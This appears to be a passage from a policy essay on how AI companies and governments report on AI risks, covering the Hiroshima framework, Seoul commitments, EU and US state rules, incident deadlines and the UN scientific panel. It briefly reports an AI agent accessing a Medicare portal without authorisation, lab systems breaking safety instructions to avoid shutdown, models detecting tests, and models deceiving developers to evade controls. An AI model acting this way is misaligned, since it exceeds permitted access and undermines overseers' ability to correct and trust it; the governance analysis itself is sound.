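A government's reputation abroad seems to affect what it says more than what it does. Governments are more likely to report on torture when their neighbours do, and the students in Magdeburg raised their pledges more readily than their contributions. The nuclear-armed states reported on disarmament in 2014 without changing their policies. The legal scholar Sachs (2020) argues that under the Paris Agreement, domestic interests will usually outweigh worries about reputation. That is probably right for expensive measures such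 as closing coal mines, though a government that depends on foreign aid or investment may have more reason to care about its reputation.

Reviews are also supposed to reassure rivals, which matters most in arms control. An unchecked arms report gives rivals almost no reassurance, because a government that was cheating would submit the same report as an honest one. If a rival thinks there is a 70% chance that a government is honest, a declaration that reports no violations should not change that estimate. If inspectors who would catch half of all cheats then find nothing, the estimate should rise to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%, where 0.15 is the chance that the government is cheating and the inspectors miss it. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check their first nuclear arms treaties, and added inspections on the ground from 1987.

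## What AI companies and governments already report

In arms control and climate treaties, governments report on themselves. Most reporting on AI comes from companies, because they train the models and know far more about them than any ministry does. These are the main schemes for regular reports:

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Any willing organisation in an eligible country | The public, through the OECD | Yearly, by invitation | Nobody |
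| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that signed | The public | No fixed schedule | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (2025) | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | At release, then at least every six months for leading models | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| California's SB 53 (2026) | Mainly large frontier developers | The public and the state's emergency office | At release, yearly or every three months, depending on the document | No inspectors; the attorney general can sue |
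| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | The public and a new state office | Much as in California | The state office; the attorney general can sue |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Governments | The other parties | Within two years of joining, then periodically | The other parties |

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit, and later that year adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In 2024 they asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD responded with its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which opened in February 2025.

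In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 39 questions in seven sections in the framework's first version. The questions range from how a company classifies risks and guards against insider threats to how it supports the UN's development goals. Many take the form "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer yes and reveal little about what it does.

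The first round produced 25 reports. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, but Meta and xAI did not. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, also filed a 14-page report. Chinese companies are not eligible, because China does not belong to the OECD and has not adopted its AI principles. The OECD sets no page limit. According to Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages, OpenAI's to 30 and Anthropic's to ten.

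#### Two answers to one question

Question 4f asked whether and how a company shares information about AI incidents with others, and whether it reports incidents publicly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers both appeared on 15 April 2025.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with a reference to a page on the company's website and one sentence about an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. It is unclear from the answer alone whether Anthropic tells the public about incidents.

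OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it shares information "when appropriate". It listed direct messages to customers, partners and researchers; legally required disclosures; public posts about incidents with a broader impact; and voluntary initiatives. It added that it weighs openness against security and confidentiality.

OpenAI's answer is more informative, but neither company gave a deadline, an example or an incident count. This would make it very hard to show later that either had failed to do what it described. The pages Anthropic refers to may contain more than OpenAI's full paragraphs, so length is a poor guide to openness. However, a company can change its website at any time, which makes it difficult to compare answers from year to year.

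Bogen and colleagues found similar problems in most of the 24 reports they read. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures, and often did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny could have answered in the most detail, but they gave less and relied on documents they had already published.

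#### The OECD's analysis

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. According to the OECD's summary of their findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms have more advanced ways of evaluating risk. Companies often worked with academics and governments, but less with civil society. Several participants said that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what among their engineers, lawyers and executives. This resembles the learning that Creamer and Simmons thought might follow from repeated human rights reports, although these companies had all chosen to take part.

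Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. They have a point, because a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that answers vaguely. But the framework is supposed to make companies' practices comparable, and Bogen and colleagues note that a company may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in its practices.

The OECD does not check the reports before publishing them, and no one has the job of questioning a company about its answers. In Bovens's terms, the company gives an account, but there is no forum to judge it.

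#### Version 2.0

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a new version intended to attract smaller companies and firms that use AI without building it (OECD, 2026). Respondents identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers, and can concentrate on the questions that suit their role. Tick-boxes replace many of the open questions. Two additions reflect promises companies made at the AI summit in New Delhi to test models in more languages and publish statistics about how people use the models.

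New questions also cover AI agents, systems that can plan and act with limited supervision. A company can tick, for example, that it limits which tools an agent may use, logs its actions or allows a person to interrupt it. A company also ticks whether it receives incident reports from others, shares its own, does both or does neither. It can then mark which of a dozen groups, such as public authorities or researchers, always have access to its reporting system and which have access only in some cases.

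Tick-boxes make the answers easier to compare, but a ticked box shows little about how well a safeguard works. The incident questions still don't cover how many incidents a company had or how long it took to report them.

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports from that year. The organisations reporting for the first time include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and the advertising company Criteo. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round (64%) had reported again, and Amazon and SoftBank were among the nine that had not. States filed a similar share, 61%, of their Arms Trade Treaty reports for 2025. In May the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use the new version, but only about 20 had done so by 30 November.

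Sixteen of the new reports, including Anthropic's, are labeled "Q2 2026" but appeared on 2 October, more than three months after that quarter ended. A company may have released a new model in the meantime.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, summarizes the main promises. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each also agreed to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

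Each company chooses its own risk threshold, much as each country sets its own climate pledge under the Paris Agreement. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, in *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, divide a safety framework into three parts: how the company identifies and assesses risks, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for decisions. Two companies can cover all three parts and still accept very different risks.

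Outsiders can easily see whether a company published a framework on time. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, concluded about a week after the deadline that the signatories had fallen short. Some were only late. By March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, included frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others.

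It is much harder to find out whether a company stayed below its thresholds, because the company runs most of the tests and interprets the results. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four major developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

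#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also change the commitment itself. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. In February 2026 it dropped this promise in a new version of the policy, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that stopping alone could leave less careful companies to set the pace.

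That argument may be right. If one of several equally advanced companies stops, the others can still build the dangerous model. But Anthropic's original pledge had no condition about competitors, and Anthropic needed nobody's consent to add one. The new condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which has no exception for companies in a close race.

Under the Paris Agreement, governments are expected to make each new pledge go further than the last, and other governments can ask about it. Anthropic faced no comparable rule or meeting, but it published the change and its reasons and promised regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders could criticise the decision, but nobody had the authority to reject it.

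### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes some reporting a legal duty. Since August 2025, any company that releases a new general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of tasks) in the EU has had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's AI Office can demand the documentation. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

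Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still applies to both.

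A signatory whose model falls into the systemic-risk group sends the AI Office two main documents. The first is a framework for managing severe risks, much like the ones companies promised in Seoul. The second is a report on the model itself, normally sent by the time the model goes on sale. It covers which risks the company looked for, how it tested for them, what safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reason to think that conclusion no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. The code also requires an evaluation by independent outsiders, with some exceptions, such as when the company cannot find qualified ones.

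Of all the AI schemes, the EU scheme is closest to the expert reviews in climate treaties. It goes further in letting the AI Office test a model itself, which would be verification in the narrow sense, while reviewers under the Paris Agreement mostly work from a government's own figures. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

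It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use these powers on a large American company. The public will also see little of the process, because signatories send the full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The journalists and campaign groups that make other reviews effective will therefore have less information.

### American state laws

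The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to report on severe risks, but some states have passed their own.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

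They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Most other schemes focus on models that a company sells or releases. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and reports tied to a release would not cover that period.

California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, including for not following their own frameworks. That isn't much for a company with billions in revenue. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic's weakening of its pause pledge would have been a violation only if the company had failed to explain the change.

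The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers. This protection may be more useful than the fines, because the state has no inspectors inside the companies. A company's staff can contradict an official report, like the defector who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The duties may change, since OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for updates to the law.

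New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also passed a law. A company may therefore have to report to several state governments about the same model, while the federal government has no legal right to those reports.

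### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

An outside auditor would add a check that the Hiroshima and Seoul schemes lack. The value of this check would depend on what the auditor may examine and who receives the findings. If an auditor reports only to the board that hired it, governments and rival companies will learn little. Meta signed the accord even though it refused the European code and has not filed a Hiroshima report. It may have found a voluntary accord without a published reporting schedule easier to accept.

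### Reports by governments

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Under Article 24, each government must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The conference decides the format of the reports.

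The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Too few had ratified it by the end of 2025. A state that became a party in 2026 would have until 2028 to file a report, so no report can be overdue yet. The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU have signed, but signing alone does not oblige them to report.

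Even complete reports would leave out much of what worries people about frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, exempts activities that protect national security, and largely excludes research and development. A government could report fully on how its welfare offices use AI without mentioning a military system or a model still in training.

### Incident reports

Several of the same schemes also require companies to send an incident report when something harmful or dangerous has happened, because a yearly report is little help in an emergency.

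The European code sets the most detailed deadlines. A signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The first report can be incomplete. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

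The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline, and California's would exclude many alarming events. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model or someone gains unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

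#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after it happened, depending on the date in June.

The table shows the latest date OpenAI could have reported under three of the deadlines above, if they had applied. The first column is for the case where OpenAI learned of the access on 1 August, and the second is for 31 August.

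| Deadline | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 4 August | 3 September |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 6 August | 5 September |
| 15 days (California) | 16 August | 15 September |
| Actual report | 10 September | 10 September |

Under a 72-hour rule, the report would have come seven to 37 days earlier. The 15-day rule might have changed nothing, since OpenAI would have met it if it learned of the access on or after 26 August. With earlier notice, Australian officials could have started checking sooner what the agent had reached and whether the weakness was still open.

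None of these deadlines would have shortened the first delay, between the access and its discovery, which lasted at least 32 days and possibly as many as 91. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a careless company more time than a careful one, because a company that does not monitor its agents may never discover the incident.

Probably none of the three rules would have applied, either. New York's law was not yet in force, and the event happened outside the EU. California's definition would probably have excluded it unless the access had caused catastrophic harm or injury, or the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In its 2025 Hiroshima report, OpenAI had promised to share incident information "when appropriate", and a report weeks after the discovery does not clearly break that promise. With a fixed deadline, Australia could at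 least have judged whether the company was late.

A company that has only three days to report may not know what its agent did, and a mistaken early account can mislead the people who rely on it. The European code addresses this by separating the first notice from the full explanation.

#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the most advanced systems. The channel would be a confidence-building measure. Each government could use it to warn the other that a dangerous event was an accident, or that a system had escaped its developer's control, before the other mistook the event for an attack.

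The analysts Lee and Hedlin argue that neither government yet receives the information it would have to send. Their claim about the United States is easy to support. Frontier developers must report incidents to California and, from January, to New York, but no federal law requires them to report incidents to the federal government. The White House could pass on what a company chose to tell it, what a state shared or what it read in the press.

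China has more of the necessary rules. Since November 2025 it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. But these rules cover harm to networks and data, so a laboratory that found a model trying to evade its controls might not have to report it if no network was damaged.

The treaty on nuclear accidents shows why domestic reporting matters. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until instruments at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders. The states that joined already owned or licensed their reactors, so an operator would normally report an accident to its own authorities first. American and Chinese officials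 don't have that kind of relationship with every company that trains a frontier model.

Better domestic reporting would not guarantee useful warnings through the channel. A government might keep quiet about an incident that revealed a military system or showed how advanced its companies were. Silence about Chernobyl became pointless for Moscow once Swedish instruments detected the radiation, but an AI incident inside a data centre may leave no trace that another country could detect.

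## The scientific panels and recurring meetings that exist for AI

Companies send their reports on AI to various offices and websites, and no recipient is responsible for assessing them together. The IPCC has that job for climate. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to do a similar job for AI, along with a yearly meeting where governments hear its findings. A separate group of scientists has reported on AI risks since 2024, and governments and companies have met at four AI summits since 2023.

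### A panel that writes its own rules

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their governments. Each year they must publish a report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research, and they can add shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. The panel must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a problem but not tell governments what to do. Its mandate excludes military AI, so diplomats discussing autonomous weapons cannot turn to it for advice.

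The Secretary-General chose a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not disqualify those who have them. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company. They may know more about the newest models than the academic members, but their employers have a stake in the panel's conclusions. The ozone treaty's technology panel has the same problem with its industry experts.

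The UN General Assembly was able to adopt the resolution without a vote partly because the text left difficult questions open. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague text. The resolution does not specify how members should select evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. The UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to devise these rules themselves, whereas at the IPCC a meeting of all member governments makes them.

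Governments no longer all agreed when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, before the panel first met. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, whose companies build many of the leading models, objected to the UN taking on a role in governing AI. Two of the panel's members are nonetheless American.

### What the first report found

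The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) appeared on 1 July, four months after the panel first met. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa told reporters that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report in 2027.

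The panel's main warning is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to test or control it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In laboratory experiments, some systems violated their safety instructions so that they would not be shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

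It also describes how few countries and companies control the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect.

The panel's discussion of AI's benefits is most useful when it explains what those benefits depend on. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands of them from blindness because an existing care network made sure they got treatment. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved mathematics practice results by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse in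 a later test. A version that gave hints improved practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results.

### How the panel weighed the evidence

IPCC reports attach a level of confidence to their main findings, so a reader can tell a well-established result from a tentative one. The UN panel's report has no such scale. It contains some verbal hedges and ends with a list of subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include whether AI will make whole economies more productive, how it will affect employment, how much it helps people make biological weapons, and whether existing rules for AI work. The economic forecasts cited in the report range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply.

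Elsewhere, readers have to judge the evidence for themselves. The panel cites an American study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. It contrasts this with Danish data that show almost no effect, and treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, so the results could differ because the researchers looked at different groups.

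The UN panel's preliminary report was written quickly and contains small inconsistencies as a result. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60% since 1940, and only for the United States. According to one chapter, women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography, while another gives a figure of 99% women and girls for deepfake videos, without limiting the claim to pornography. These inconsistencies don't undermine the main findings, but the IPCC has two rounds of review partly to catch such errors. The UN panel plans to consult outside experts more widely now that the preliminary report is out.

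Ressa called the text "the minimum we all agree on", but the disclaimer at the front claims only "a broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. Since the members did not mark the points they disagreed about, a government that dislikes a finding can suggest that some of the experts disagreed with it, and nobody outside the panel can easily show otherwise.

### What only the developers know

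Some gaps in the evidence come from developers' control of information rather than from haste. Developers can watch how their own systems behave, and they design most of the safety tests. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly see the test data that companies decide to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Bengio told reporters that companies also use models internally that the rest of the world does not have.

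The panel relied on Anthropic's own publications for much of its account of Claude Mythos, a model to which Anthropic restricted access because it was so good at finding security flaws. Such models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also succeeded at 83.1% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided a partial check. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla could confirm that the flaws in its own code were real, but it could not establish what else the models could do.

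Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 in the open air without anyone's permission, but they cannot measure a model inside a company's data centre without being given access. The panel can therefore tell every government what the published research shows, but it can seldom contradict a company's account of its own model unless an outsider has had access to it. When asked at the launch what would fill the gaps in the evidence, Ressa put access for independent evaluators and official statisticians first.

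The panel also needs measurements it can repeat. In the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University argues that nobody can tell whether AI policies work without comparing risks from one year to the next. The panel's first report offers little basis for such comparisons. Many of its figures on capabilities are scores on standard tests, and the panel points out that AI models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of them. Tests with near-perfect scores can't show whether next year's models are more capable. Fournier-Tombs suggests that national bodies could also assess their own countries' risks and report them to the UN, but no government currently has to do so.

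### The International AI Safety Report

Another international group of scientists assessed AI before the UN panel did. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, with support from 28 countries and the EU. Bengio led that project as well. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first edition came about.

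| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution | British commission, at first for one year |
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Independent experts under a chair who controls the content |
| Role of governments | Appoint members and hear updates; no approval of the text | About 30 countries, the EU and the UN name advisers, who comment on drafts |
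| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | Risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI |
| Frequency | Yearly, plus thematic briefs | An interim report in May 2024, then full reports in early 2025 and early 2026 |

The narrower report has more room for technical detail, but it leaves out much of what many governments care about, including the benefits of AI. Ireland's adviser complained in a short published dissent that the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative". The dissent did little harm to the report, and it showed readers what one government's representative objected to, which the UN panel's disclaimer does not.

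The two reports are not fully independent. The UN panel's central idea is an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. The panel cites the 2026 edition of the safety report for this idea and for its conclusion about developers' goodwill. Governments should therefore not treat a warning that appears in both reports as independently confirmed, especially since Bengio helped to lead both.

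### The Global Dialogue

The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly allows the Dialogue up to two days a year, with speeches by ministers, a presentation by the panel and themed discussions. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups can take part. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary that governments do not negotiate. According to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that the priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

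The resolution made the Dialogue a place for discussion and gave the first meeting, in Geneva, no power to decide anything, although Ressa had said at the launch of the report that "the prescribing" would happen there. Bargaining should start with the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

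So far the Dialogue performs none of the functions of a review conference. Governments don't have to report to it, and they have made no commitments there that a later meeting could examine or tighten. A minister can describe a national AI policy in flattering terms, and no one has to answer any doubts other delegates have about the description.

If governments agreed on even a short list of priorities at the 2027 talks, delegates to later meetings could ask each other what they had done about them. The list would still be much weaker than the NPT's 2010 action plan. The resolution doesn't set out what happens if a government objects to the common understandings, which may well happen, since the United States has already voted against the panel's members.

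### Four summits

The AI summits began before the Dialogue and have produced more specific promises. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

The Seoul summit came closest to starting a review cycle, because it made the next summit, in Paris, the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised. But the Paris summit did not include a formal review in which each company had to account for its framework, so outside groups were left to check which companies had kept their promise.

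Later hosts changed the summits' focus. The Paris summit gave much more attention to investment and economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. In New Delhi, companies made new promises without first having to explain how they had kept their old ones. Each host government sets its own agenda, and the summits have no permanent secretariat to keep a list of earlier commitments and present it to the next meeting. By contrast, every NPT conference has to work through the same treaty, whoever presides.

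The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the summits and similar gatherings as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", which fits the summits' record. It calls a UN platform "one promising option" for more continuous talks, but the UN created the panel and UN officials staff it, so it may be inclined to favor a UN platform.

### How close governments should be to the science

The panel's design was a choice between several proposals, and its first year gives some idea of how the others might have worked.

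Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single report could be fast, rigorous, inclusive and politically accepted at once, so they proposed two. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years, as they do at the IPCC. Outside the UN, independent scientists would produce a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The paper advised against a scientist-led report under the UN because they thought it might dilute the discussion of risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

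The General Assembly created almost exactly what they had advised against. They were partly right about dilution. The preliminary report covers topics from crop forecasts to AI toys in about 40 pages and gives only a few paragraphs to how people might lose control of AI agents, although its summary features that danger prominently. The safety report still covers the subject at length. The American vote seems to support their point about legitimacy, but a process modelled on the IPCC probably would not have won American support either, since the United States has also left the IPCC.

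*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a compromise while governments were still negotiating the resolution. Between 15 and 20 experts would draft the yearly report, and an elected council of 40 governments would approve it. The council would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 governments voted. Changing the experts' wording would take the same majority, so a single government could not hold up a sentence as it can at the IPCC and could only add a footnote of dissent. Fourteen governments acting together could still block the whole report.

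The footnotes might have been the most valuable part. The United States can now reject the panel without identifying any finding it considers wrong. With a seat on the council, it could have recorded a specific objection in a footnote or let the text stand. This review would have taken time. The proposed council would meet three times a year, and the panel finished its report only five days before the Geneva meeting. Governments would have needed a draft weeks earlier, so the figures, which ran to May, would have been older. Morse and colleagues would also have kept people with current ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, which would have excluded the four members from technology companies.

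Bengio defends the current separation of evidence from what people want. He told reporters that mixing the two distorts the evidence, and pointed to the political fights over the IPCC's summaries. But governments also come to accept the findings as their own through those fights. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, as quoted in UN News' *‘The science is here’*. That is true of any government that received the report, but no government approved its text, so each can still say that it never agreed to the findings.

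Oweke similarly warns that scientists who are completely cut off from governments may produce findings nobody uses. He writes that developing countries wanted a modest channel through which governments could guide the panel, and that richer countries opposed this during the negotiations. His former role gives him a reason to favour the developing countries' position, but his concern is fair. The panel does have some contact with governments, as its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. On 19 June 2026 they took questions there, many of them about the gap between countries that build AI and those that only use it. The report discusses that gap at length, but the exchange took place 12 days before publication, too late to have had much influence on the text.

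The panel may also depend more on certain governments and officials than its rules suggest. The General Assembly told the UN to support it within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. The panel's secretariat says it could not have done its work without money or other help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, although staff from other UN agencies help, and the editors answer to the panel on content. Nothing suggests that donors or officials changed a finding. Still, a few donors could slow the work by giving less, as the dispute over the IPCC's budget has shown.

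The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, rejects the idea of an IPCC for AI. People who share its view can argue that AI changes too quickly for an official consensus, and that a UN panel gives one set of opinions an authority that competing researchers lack. In its first year, the panel produced a usable summary within months, which does not support the worry about speed. The panel also depends on other researchers' work and has not displaced them.

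The worry about authority is harder to dismiss. On the day the report came out, Guterres used it to tell governments "do not wait", which is policy advice. The panel itself writes that "the most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. That is close to a recommendation, and the resolution does not specify who should decide when a description of the evidence has become a recommendation.

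## How a review cycle for AI development could be designed

Companies already report on AI to the public and to officials in Brussels and California, but no meeting of governments receives these reports and can act on them. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would create such a meeting.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, under which companies may continue large-scale training only while government testers consider the risk acceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, goes further. It would ban large training runs until people know how to safely build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental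 task. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out a similar plan article by article. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such limits should end.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. But a milder treaty would face many of the same procedural choices.

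### Who reports

Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, each government reports the training runs of every company in its territory. If a company hides a run, its government is accountable to the other governments and can use its police and courts to investigate. But a government may want to protect a leading company, and its officials may not understand the information they pass on.

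Developers could instead report directly to an international secretariat. That would be faster, but a company is not a party to the treaty, and only its own government can force it to comply. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a study of inspectors in arms control, recommends starting with government oversight of laboratories while laying the groundwork for multilateral institutions.

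As a reasonable compromise, the developer could send the same report to its government and the secretariat on the same day, and the government would be legally responsible for the report's accuracy. The United States would first need a federal reporting law.

A second source of data would make it riskier for developers to leave things out of their reports. Scholefield and colleagues would require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report how much each customer uses. If a developer declares a training run and its cloud provider reports twice as much computing, reviewers can ask the developer about the difference. This check does not work for a developer that owns its data centres.

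### What they report

Six subjects would cover most of what the proposals and existing laws ask for. The timetable below is one possibility.

| Subject | What reviewers could learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | How much training a company could do | Every three months |
| Large training runs | Planned size, purpose and methods | Before the run starts |
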